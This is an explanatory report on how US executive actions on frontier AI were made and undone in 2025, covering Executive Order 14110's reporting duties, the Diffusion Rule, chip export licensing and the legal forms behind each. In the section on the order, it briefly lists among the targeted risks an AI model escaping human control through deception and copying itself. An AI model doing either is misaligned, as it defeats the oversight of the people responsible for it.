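# The rapid reversal of US executive actions on frontier AI in 2025

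## How executive orders, rules, licences, statutes and contracts are made and undone

In 2025 the United States government reversed three sets of controls on advanced artificial intelligence. On 20 January President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden had used in October 2023 to require developers of the largest AI models to report to the government. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation from Biden's last week in office that would have required licences worldwide for exports of advanced AI chips and some model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters). In July the government told the American chip maker Nvidia that it would license sales of its H20 chip to China, three months after blocking them.

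All three controls rested on executive action, in which a president or an agency used powers that Congress had already granted, without a new vote in Congress. They targeted two points where a government can control the technology: the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and the specialised chips, most of them Nvidia's, that those companies need in large quantities. The first control was a presidential order, the second an agency rule, and the third a series of licensing decisions. A control's legal form determines who can undo it, how quickly, and whether a judge can intervene. Statutes and contracts are the usual alternatives to these three forms.

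### Executive orders

An executive order is a signed directive from the president to federal agencies. No statute gives the president a general power to issue one, but few people dispute that the power exists. According to *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Richards, 2021), the real constraint is that each order needs a source of authority, either the president's own constitutional powers or a power that Congress has delegated. The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 relied on power delegated by the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government gather information from industry.

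Under a 1962 order by President Kennedy, a draft executive order should go to the White House budget office, then to the attorney general, then to the office that publishes the Federal Register (the government's daily gazette), and finally to the president. Presidents face no penalty for skipping these steps and have done so for important orders.

A president can undo an executive order immediately by signing another, without giving public notice or consulting Congress or the courts. Until a president does so, the order stays in force, even after the president who issued it has left office. Wilhelm, also of the Congressional Research Service, quotes an adviser to George W. Bush who said in 2008 that future presidents would have to "repeal or live with" a Bush order on budget earmarks. Presidents have mostly chosen to repeal their predecessors' orders. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush required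 federal contractors to post notices telling workers they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reinstated the requirement in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in January 2009.

Revoking an executive order does not remove the rules that agencies have issued under it, which stay in effect until the agencies rescind them. So when Obama revoked two of Bush's orders on rulemaking in 2009, he also told agencies to rescind whatever they had issued to carry them out. If Congress writes an order's terms into a statute, as it did with sanctions on Russia, the president must follow the statute's procedure to end them. Congress can also cancel an order that rests on delegated power, but a president who supports the order can veto the bill. One study that Richards cites found that Congress had modified fewer than 4% of executive orders.

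Courts offer little help to anyone who wants to keep an executive order in force. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president's actions are not directly reviewable under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how agencies act and how courts review them. Litigants avoid this limit by suing the officials who carry out an order. A bare revocation gives them almost nothing to challenge, because it ends a duty and leaves officials with nothing to carry out.

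### Agency rules and the demand for reasons

A rule is a binding regulation that an agency issues under a power in a statute. Under the APA's ordinary procedure, the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and then publishes a final rule with an explanation, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. The APA defines rulemaking to include repeal, so an agency must normally follow the same steps to repeal a rule, which usually takes many months. Agencies can shorten the process for good cause or when a rule involves military or foreign affairs. Some use an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has answered public comments.

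The agency must also give reasons for a reversal, and courts can strike the reversal down if those reasons are inadequate. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Transportation Department had ordered car makers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts. In 1981, under a new president and before the requirement took effect, the department's road-safety agency rescinded it because most makers were going to fit belts that drivers could detach. Insurers sued, and the Supreme Court found the rescission arbitrary, chiefly because the agency had not considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. On this view, a change of administration can justify reconsidering a rule, but the agency must still explain how its evidence supports its choice.

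*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) made it easier for agencies to justify a change of policy. The case arose after the Federal Communications Commission stopped excusing isolated swear words on television. The Court held that an agency must acknowledge that it is changing course and give good reasons for the new policy, but need not prove that they are better than the reasons for the old one. The agency owes a fuller explanation than it would for a first decision if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

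In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court set aside the department's decision to end a programme that protected from deportation many people who had come to the country as children. The programme had begun as a memorandum, without notice and comment, but the Court still faulted the department for not considering how participants had relied on it, or whether to keep the protection while withdrawing the benefits that came with it. As is typical, the ruling left the department free to try again with a better explanation. Such review delays a determined administration more often than it defeats one, although a delay can outlast a presidential term.

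### The exemption for export rules

The new administration dropped its predecessor's Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply, as an earlier administration had done with the seat-belt rule in *State Farm*. But the *State Farm* line of cases barely applies to export controls such as the Diffusion Rule.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts functions under ECRA from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), including section 553, which sets out the notice-and-comment process, and sections 701 to 706, which provide for judicial review and prohibit arbitrary action. The two exceptions concern hearings before the government imposes penalties.

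The Export Administration Act of 1979 had the same exemption as ECRA, and a volume from the National Academies Press described the 1979 act as the only major export control statute to shield Commerce from APA review. But Congress also stated in the older law, under the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, that it intended the department to propose new controls and hear comments before they took effect, where practicable. ECRA has no such general statement, though it does require the president to notify the responsible committees of Congress before the regulations change.

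The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can tighten or relax its rules very quickly. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which relaxed the treatment of Nvidia's H200 chip, was a final rule that took effect on the day it was published, 15 January 2026, with no deadline for comments. BIS can also take comments after a rule takes effect. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reported that the bureau would accept comments until 19 January 2027 on a rule due to take effect on 19 November 2026.

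One official document suggests that Commerce did have to follow the APA's rulemaking procedure to rescind the Diffusion Rule. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision issued in May 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, cites section 553 in a footnote for the steps Commerce would have to take, without discussing the exemption in section 4821. That footnote is hard to reconcile with the text of section 4821 or with what BIS did, which was to publish the rescission and put it into force on the same day. The APA therefore does not explain why BIS took so long to rescind the rule.

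A company can still challenge an export rule in court by arguing that BIS has violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory authority, but these claims are hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile firm contested its place on the government's list of restricted buyers. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled out APA review, asked only whether Commerce had violated a clear command in the statute, and thought the firm unlikely to succeed. Some recent controls may be more vulnerable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether ECRA lets BIS regulate the renting out of computing power, since the bureau had backed a bill granting that authority and the bill had not become law.

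### Licences and the license review policy

When a rule requires a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which usually consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy before deciding. A licence covers specified goods and a specified buyer, generally for four years. Under the EAR, BIS may revise, suspend or revoke a licence at any time without notice. The holder can appeal within the Commerce Department, but the ECRA exemption rules out ordinary judicial review. ECRA also makes information about individual licences confidential.

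For each class of goods, the EAR set a license review policy, the standard by which BIS judges applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS expects to refuse, while under case-by-case review it weighs each application without a starting assumption. The January 2026 rule moved the H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau, subject to conditions. BIS must publish a rule to change the written policy, but it has plenty of discretion in applying it. It can approve applications despite a presumption of denial, or leave them unanswered under case-by-case review.

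BIS can also impose a licence requirement by sending a letter to a particular company, which then needs a licence for the exports the letter specifies. The government used this method for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. BIS can impose or withdraw such a requirement without publishing anything in the Federal Register.

### Rules that stay on the books without enforcement

An agency can also leave a rule in place and stop enforcing it. Courts seldom intervene, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts presumptively cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce. In that case, prisoners facing lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs for executions, a purpose it had never approved, and the agency refused. The Court reasoned that an agency, like a prosecutor, has to ration its staff and money, and that it does not use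 force against anyone's liberty or property when it declines to act.

The justices did not decide what would follow if an agency adopted a general policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its statutory duties. Commerce's statement of May 2025 covered a whole rule and every company subject to it, so it looks more like such a policy than like the refusal of a single request. Courts have had little occasion to consider this, because the ECRA exemption removes the usual cause of action and a plaintiff must have been injured by the lapse in enforcement, which the firms most affected welcomed.

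GAO reviewed Commerce's press release under the Congressional Review Act, which requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses and to GAO's head before it takes effect, and gives Congress 60 days to disapprove it by a special procedure. ECRA does not exempt export rules from the act. Commerce argued that the press release only told the public how it meant to use its enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed because the policy was final, applied across the board, and suspended the licensing and reporting duties that the earlier rule would have imposed.

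In 2024 GAO had found that the Education Department did not need to submit a policy of holding off student-loan penalties for twelve months, because borrowers still owed their payments and interest kept accruing. Under the Diffusion Rule policy, by contrast, the duty to comply itself no longer applied. GAO's decision on that policy had little practical effect. GAO cannot compel an agency to submit a rule, and most courts read the Congressional Review Act as barring lawsuits over a failure to do so. The law firm Pillsbury reported after the decision that BIS had not submitted the press release or indicated whether it would.

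BIS could have used a more formal tool than a non-enforcement statement, as it did for a different export rule. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), a published final rule, suspended that rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. Companies could read in the regulations what applied to them. Under a non-enforcement statement, the legal duty remains, and companies depend on the agency not changing its mind.

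### Statutes and contracts

Passing or repealing a federal statute takes a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. There is no comment period, but the bills and votes are public. A court can strike down a statute only if it conflicts with the Constitution. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law on how passports should describe Jerusalem because the power to recognise foreign sovereigns belongs to the president alone.

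A statute can weaken without being repealed. Congress may give it an expiry date, as it has repeatedly done with the Defense Production Act, or refuse to fund its implementation. An agency may also decline to enforce it, as in *Heckler*.

A contract is made by agreement between the government and a company, and ordinarily neither can change it alone. But federal contracts usually let the government end them for its own convenience if it pays the contractor's costs and a share of profit for work already done. A contractor that sues for breach can generally win money but not force the government to continue the contract.

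### Four dates in a reversal

Accounts of these reversals often give one date for what may be four separate events:

- the announcement, when officials make the decision public;
- the practical end, when people subject to the control can stop complying without expecting a penalty;
- the removal of the text, when the order or rule ceases to be law;
- the replacement, when a new control takes effect.

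Revoking an executive order normally cancels its text and ends the duties it imposed on the day the revocation becomes public. Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 did this, ending the order's reporting duty. A licensing policy, however, may end in practice while its text stays unchanged.

For the Diffusion Rule, the four events took place over eighteen months. Commerce published its press release in two versions. According to the PDF, dated 12 May 2025, the department had "initiated" a rescission, and according to the web page, dated 13 May, it had "announced" one. Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the process. In practice the rule ended with the announcement, because the department said it had told enforcement staff not to apply the rule, and most of the rule's requirements were not due to take effect until 15 May. The law firm Baker McKenzie advised at the time that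 the regulations had effectively returned to their earlier state, with licence requirements for China and certain other countries still in force, although the text in the Code of Federal Regulations had not changed.

A new rule removed the text on 19 November 2026, the day the rule was published and took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports on that rule but mistakenly dates the rescission to 2025.

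The replacement could have come sooner, because a draft rule requiring American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world had reached review by other agencies before the administration withdrew it on 13 March 2026, as Eastland (2026) reported for Bloomberg in *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*. Eventually, one document removed the old rule and introduced the new controls. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it removed the control on model weights and replaced the worldwide licence requirement for chips with narrower controls on particular countries and on data centres serving Chinese companies.

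## October 2023 to January 2025: reporting duties for frontier models under Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of its provisions assigned work to federal agencies, such as writing guidelines and assessing risks. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from private companies developing the most powerful AI models and from owners of the largest computing clusters (groups of linked machines that can work on one task). Commerce responded with one compulsory survey and one proposed regulation, which it had not finalised when Trump revoked the order.

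### Who had to report, and what

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), placed the main reporting duty on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model. It defined this as a model that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws for cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.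 A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to keep users from its dangerous abilities.

Such a company had to keep the government informed, on an ongoing basis, about:

- its current and planned training, including its physical and cybersecurity protections against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and possessed the model's weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous or faulty behaviour, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

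The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over test results only from tests they had already run on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Nothing in section 4.2 allowed the government to delay a training run or block a release.

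The duty to report clusters was broader in one respect, because it applied to any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed one. A cloud provider that trained no models of its own still had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. A separate part of section 4.2 required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained large models. That part relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

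### The thresholds

A developer cannot be sure before training whether a model will be dangerous, but it can estimate how much computation the training will take. The order therefore set interim thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Because a model trained on gene sequences may lack the broad data and tens of billions of parameters that the definition required, the order applied the interim duty to "any model" above the thresholds.

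The reporting duty covered a computing cluster if its machines sat in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second for AI training. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format, so reaching the threshold would take roughly 100,000 of them. The order did not specify a number format, and in 8-bit arithmetic, where the H100 is twice as fast, about 50,000 would be enough.

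The model and cluster thresholds were closely related. Training time is the number of operations divided by the speed the cluster actually reaches, so a cluster exactly at the threshold and running at its theoretical peak would need

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about 11.6 days, to complete a training run at the model threshold. Real clusters fall well short of their peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other. At 35% utilisation the same run takes 10^6 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.9 million seconds, which is 33 days. In other words, the smallest reportable cluster could train a reportable general model in about a month. It could reach the biological threshold in 17 minutes at peak speed, or 48 minutes at 35%.

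A cluster a tenth of that size would need about 330 days at 35% utilisation to reach 10^26 operations. Its owner would not have had to report the cluster, but the developer would still have had to report a model trained on it with that many operations.

These figures were meant to be temporary. The order required Commerce to define its own technical conditions, after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly.

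### The Defense Production Act as legal basis

The reporting duty rested on section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), codified at 50 U.S.C. 4555. It authorises the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as necessary or appropriate to administer the act. The power expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Wilful refusal is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. President Obama had delegated the power to Commerce in Executive Order 13603 of 2012, and Commerce had passed it on to BIS.

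BIS explained its reasoning in the preamble to the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). Makers of aircraft, tanks, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, and dual-use foundation models could improve these products. The government therefore needed to know how many firms could build such models, so that it could step in if the defence industry lacked access to them. It also needed test results, because an unreliable model in a weapon could kill people. It needed details of security measures because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model the armed forces depended on. BIS added that the government had to prepare the defence industry for the possibility that foreign adversaries or terrorists would use the models themselves.

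Critics thought this stretched a wartime procurement law into a general power over AI. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that the reporting duty went beyond the act's text and historical uses, and pointed out that the order was driven by concerns about broad social harms, including algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, the opening speaker objected that the administration was using emergency powers to collect sensitive proprietary data even though Congress had chosen not to authorise special regulation of AI. In June 2024 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that the act was meant for securing supplies in wartime. According to *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), by the Americans for Prosperity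 Foundation, which opposed the order, she replied with other examples of the act's use, such as semiconductors, but did not defend its use for AI.

Those examples do answer part of the complaint. In testimony to a House subcommittee, the BIS official responsible for the surveys counted more than 60 industry assessments and 150 surveys over 38 years (Rozman-Kendler, 2024, *Statement of Thea D. Rozman-Kendler*). They covered clothing and footwear, health products, satellite imagery and semiconductors, and few had anything to do with a war. A 2010 assessment of counterfeit electronics eventually led to Senate hearings and changes in the law on government purchasing. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, Congress told Commerce to use the DPA to survey the microelectronics industry. So BIS had precedent when it sent a compulsory questionnaire to the makers of a technology with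 military uses.

The order's other requirements have weaker precedents. The surveys in Rozman-Kendler's testimony were studies of particular industries or problems, while the order called for continuing reports that included safety test results for individual products. The nearest parallel in her testimony is the annual reports from defence exporters on offsets (benefits that foreign governments demand when they buy arms), but those reports come under a separate section of the act that Congress wrote for offsets.

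Officials' descriptions of the purpose also helped the critics. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, told the press that the government wanted to know AI systems were safe before companies released them to the public, according to the law firm Mintz's briefing *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024). Rozman-Kendler testified that the data would inform safety standards that developers could adopt. Neither aim has much to do with whether industry can supply the armed forces, although Rozman-Kendler also mentioned the use of AI in national defence.

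The government probably had the better legal argument for a single survey, given how broadly Congress worded section 705. A permanent reporting system justified by public safety would have been more vulnerable to legal challenge. No court decided the matter before the order was revoked. According to a 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the DPA is unlikely to be a stable basis for compulsory vetting of AI models. Vetting would require broader legal authority than reporting did, since it implies that the government could withhold approval.

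### The survey of January 2024

BIS sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. Raimondo announced it at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. According to an article carried by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, she said it required companies to tell the government every time they trained a new large language model and to share the safety results. She did not say when the requirement would take effect or what the government might do with the information.

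On 29 January 2024 the administration announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), developers of the most powerful systems "now must share" safety test results. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report those clusters. *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced* (2024), a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, links the announcement to the Bureau of Industry and Security's survey.

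The survey was narrower than the announcement suggested. BIS sent it only to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Later official descriptions were also more modest. In May 2024 Rozman-Kendler listed the survey among projects still under way, and in September the BIS press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called it a "pilot survey". The order had asked for information on an ongoing basis, which a pilot survey could not provide for long.

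In the proposed rule, BIS referred to companies that had completed the survey and said it had collected information responsive to section 4.2. BIS did not publish the companies' names, number or answers. The DPA treats such submissions as confidential unless the president determines that withholding them would harm the national defence.

It is also unclear whether any of these answers concerned a model above the threshold. BIS estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the model threshold. The companies may have mostly described their plans, security, and tests on smaller models.

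The public could learn little about the filings. In *AI disclosures*, a freedom-of-information request filed in July 2024, Holmes (2024) asked NIST for all records that companies had sent under section 4.2, although BIS had run the survey. The request named Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. A NIST analyst's reply, an attachment and a one-line email, left unclear whether NIST held any such records.

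### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS proposed a permanent reporting system on 11 September 2024 (89 Fed. Reg. 73612), more than ten months after Biden signed the order. Because the rule rested on the DPA, the exemption of export rules from public comment requirements did not cover it, and BIS asked for comments by 11 October.

The rule would have added a section to the regulations on industrial surveys. Anyone covered would have had to email BIS on 15 January, April, July and October about large training runs or cluster acquisitions that they were carrying out or planned within six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, with 30 days for answers, 14 days to complete a deficient answer and seven days to clarify one. A company whose activity had stopped would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

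Companies that had answered the January survey would have had to report only changes since then. The rule would also have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and anyone located in the United States, and its definition of a company could include universities and research centres.

The proposal kept the main threshold for models but altered the others:

| | Executive Order 14110, interim | Proposed rule |
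|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's theoretical peak speed | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20 operations a second, without sparsity |
| Cluster's network links | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
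| Cluster's location | A single data centre | No such condition |

Chip makers often quote higher speeds that assume sparsity, a technique in which a chip skips multiplications by zero. Excluding sparsity meant that those figures alone would not make a cluster count. The faster network requirement would also have removed some clusters, while dropping the single-site condition could have brought in machines spread across several buildings. BIS also added a convention that multiplying two numbers and adding a third would count as two operations. Without such a convention, two developers could calculate totals for the same training run that differed by a factor of two.

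The proposal repeated the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, but it would have required companies to notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations, whatever the model could do. Fine-tuning, which adapts a model after its main training run, would also have counted as training.

BIS also proposed to widen the questions it could ask developers. The order lists three subjects, but the proposal attributed a fourth to it, covering other information about safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. The draft regulation included this fourth subject and added that BIS's questions might go beyond all four. This addition was risky because the text of section 4.2 did not support it and critics already doubted the rule's statutory basis.

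The expected burden was small. BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. It planned to collect the reports under a paperwork approval it already held for industrial surveys, so it would not have needed a new one.

### Comments and fate

BIS asked in particular for views on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store information it called extremely sensitive. Some groups thought the proposal required too little. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wanted a confidential channel for workers to report national security risks, because a company might miss or hide a finding. It also wanted a registry of large collections of advanced chips in the United States, so that BIS could track hardware that might be used to train dual-use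 models.

IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from an AI policy think tank, similarly proposed voluntary reporting by individual staff and outsiders, changes to the notification process, and a larger role for independent evaluators. Both groups had identified a real weakness in the proposal, which would have left the government almost entirely dependent on what companies told it, with no way to detect a missing notification. Critics in Congress had already argued that the DPA did not authorise the scheme and that it forced firms to hand over trade secrets. Changing the reporting schedule would not have resolved either objection.

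BIS did not issue a final rule in the 101 days between the close of the comment period and the change of administration. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. BIS appears to have published neither a final rule nor a notice of withdrawal since then, which would leave the proposal formally pending. Because a proposed rule binds nobody, there was no requirement for BIS to repeal, and no company ever had to file the proposed quarterly reports.

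## January to July 2025: the revocation of Executive Order 14110 and what outlasted it

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office and 448 days after Biden signed it. The revocation was one line of Executive Order 14148, which the Federal Register (2025) published on 28 January. That order cancelled 67 of Biden's executive orders and 11 of his memoranda. According to Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236* (2025), no president had ever revoked so many in a single order.

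The AI order was item (ggg) on the list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination of federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump attacked Biden's policies on diversity, the border and the climate, but did not mention AI. The omission had no legal effect, because a president need not justify revoking an order. Trump also told the heads of the White House's domestic and economic policy councils to review everything agencies had done under the revoked documents and to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate", but he gave no standard for deciding what was appropriate.

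On 23 January, Trump issued Executive Order 14179, titled *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Biden's order had ended three days earlier, and section 5 of the new order, which dealt with what agencies had done under Biden's, refers to it as already revoked. *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), a White House fact sheet issued the same day as the new order, nevertheless credited the new order with the revocation.

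Executive Order 14179 directed the president's science and technology adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to immediately review all actions taken under Executive Order 14110 and identify any that conflicted, or might conflict, with a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed. Repealing a rule usually takes months, so agencies that could not finish immediately had to give companies some relief in the meantime by granting whatever exemptions the existing rules permitted.

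The order singled out two memoranda in which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had told agencies how to use and buy AI, and it gave OMB 60 days to revise them. Trump set no deadline for the rest of the review.

### The arguments over revocation

In its fact sheet, the White House said that Biden's order had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" and argued that the order's requirements would stifle private innovation and threaten American technological leadership. It added that American AI should be free from ideological bias. Trump was also keeping a campaign promise. *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that the 2024 Republican platform had pledged to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation.

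Supporters in Congress objected more generally to regulating AI. *Trump administration signals support for domestic AI development* (2025), a client note from the law firm Davis Polk, quotes a March 2024 article in which Senator Ted Cruz and former Senator Phil Gramm warned that Biden's "aggressive regulation" could make the United States lose its lead in AI and the prosperity that would come with it. *2023 AI Safety Executive Order Revoked and What Lies Ahead for AI* (2025), a note from the law firm Quarles, suggested that competition with China was behind the revocation.

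The White House fact sheet did not name a specific requirement or estimate the burden. The order mainly required companies to report, and the staff time BIS expected this to take was a trivial expense for a firm that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. Cruz and Gramm's argument is harder to answer, because a government that collects safety test results may later want the power to act on them.

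IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that some people who work on AI expected companies to take the revocation as permission to resist safety efforts, while others saw an opening for safety-minded companies to go on shaping the rules. Davis Polk predicted that the lack of federal legislation would encourage more state AI laws, beyond those already passed in Colorado, California and Utah. If so, companies could face several state duties instead of one federal duty, which advocates of light regulation did not want.

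The most specific warning concerned the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tested frontier models. In *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that abolishing the institute would harm both industry and the public by leaving a vacuum. The revocation did not abolish the institute, and most of the order's other products also survived the first day.

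### Why the products did not fall with the order

By January 2025, agencies had done most of what Biden had asked. The law firm Mintz (2025) counted over 60 existing studies, reports, guidance documents and agency councils, and called the repeal symbolic to some degree. The word "symbolic" also appears in an Associated Press report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025).

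Revoking an executive order withdraws its instructions to officials but does not undo what they have already done, because they usually acted on powers that Congress had given their agencies. The law firm Venable (2016) explained before Trump's first term that a president cannot cancel an agency's final actions by executive order.

How easily an agency can undo an action depends on the action's form. According to the Congressional Research Service's *With the Stroke of a Pen* (2016), a new president can have agencies withdraw guidance, policy statements and letters almost immediately, because these were issued without public comment and generally lack the force of law. The president can also freeze rules that agencies have proposed but not finished. Final rules are harder to remove, and courts have typically rejected agencies' attempts to skip public comment on a repeal by claiming good cause.

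Contracts also delay the effect of a revocation. Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Rescinds 78 Executive Orders and Presidential Memorandums* (2025) warned government contractors that clauses written to carry out a revoked order could stay in their contracts until agencies changed the purchasing rules. Even then, a changed rule normally applies only to new contracts.

Finished reports, such as the NIST guide to the risks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), were the least exposed to the revocation because they need no continuing authority. Programmes depended more on the new administration's goodwill. The National AI Research Resource pilot, run by the National Science Foundation to give researchers computing power, data and models, was due to last until January 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation expected the pilot's existing projects to continue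 but thought it might stop accepting new ones. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan, which Executive Order 14179 had commissioned, called for a lasting operation to run the resource.

Final rules had the strongest legal protection, although lawyers were unsure of this at first. *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (Hunton Andrews Kurth, National Law Review, 2025) lists two that drew at least partly on the order, the AI Diffusion Rule and a health department rule on health software certification and algorithm transparency. The revocation alone did not repeal either rule, because the agencies had issued both under their own statutory powers.

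### The reporting requests and the cloud proposal

The duty to report frontier models and large computing clusters was the main part of the order that did not survive the revocation. The law firm Davis Polk concluded that the revocation nullified the requirement to give the government safety test results. Companies had already answered the only survey BIS sent out, and the unfinished proposal for quarterly reports fell under the freeze on new regulations that Trump also ordered on 20 January.

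Executive Order 14148 did not change section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) or the delegation that let Commerce use it. BIS could therefore have sent AI developers another compulsory survey the day after the revocation, but it was no longer instructed to do so, and the White House no longer wanted the answers.

Trump's allies had also criticised Biden's use of the DPA in other fields. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called it an "egregious misuse of executive power", according to Lawfare. In March 2025 Trump cancelled several of Biden's findings under the act, including those on heat pumps and hydrogen equipment, in a second mass revocation, *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Lawfare inferred that he meant to reserve emergency powers for matters his supporters regarded as national security. The AI reporting duty does not easily fit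 that explanation, because BIS had justified it by the needs of the armed forces.

The order also led Commerce to propose a rule in January 2024 requiring customer checks by cloud providers, companies that rent out computing power over the internet. American providers would have had to report foreign customers' large training runs and supply information on those customers' identities. Commerce took comments but published no final rule before Biden left office. The January 2025 freeze stopped the proposal from advancing until the new administration had reviewed it.

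Commerce's proposed rule carried out both Biden's order and Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The earlier order told Commerce to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities. Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's order but left Trump's in place. Commerce therefore lost the instruction to require reports of training runs, but it could still have finished the identity-check half of the rule.

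### Guidance on the government's own use of AI

OMB had issued the two memoranda in 2024. M-24-10, from March, required agencies to evaluate and monitor their AI systems and reduce the risks, with special protections for uses that affected people's rights or safety. M-24-18, from the autumn, covered how agencies buy AI. OMB missed Trump's 60-day deadline of 24 March 2025 by ten days.

On 3 April the Office of Management and Budget replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), and M-24-18 with M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). Each new memorandum rescinded its predecessor in one sentence.

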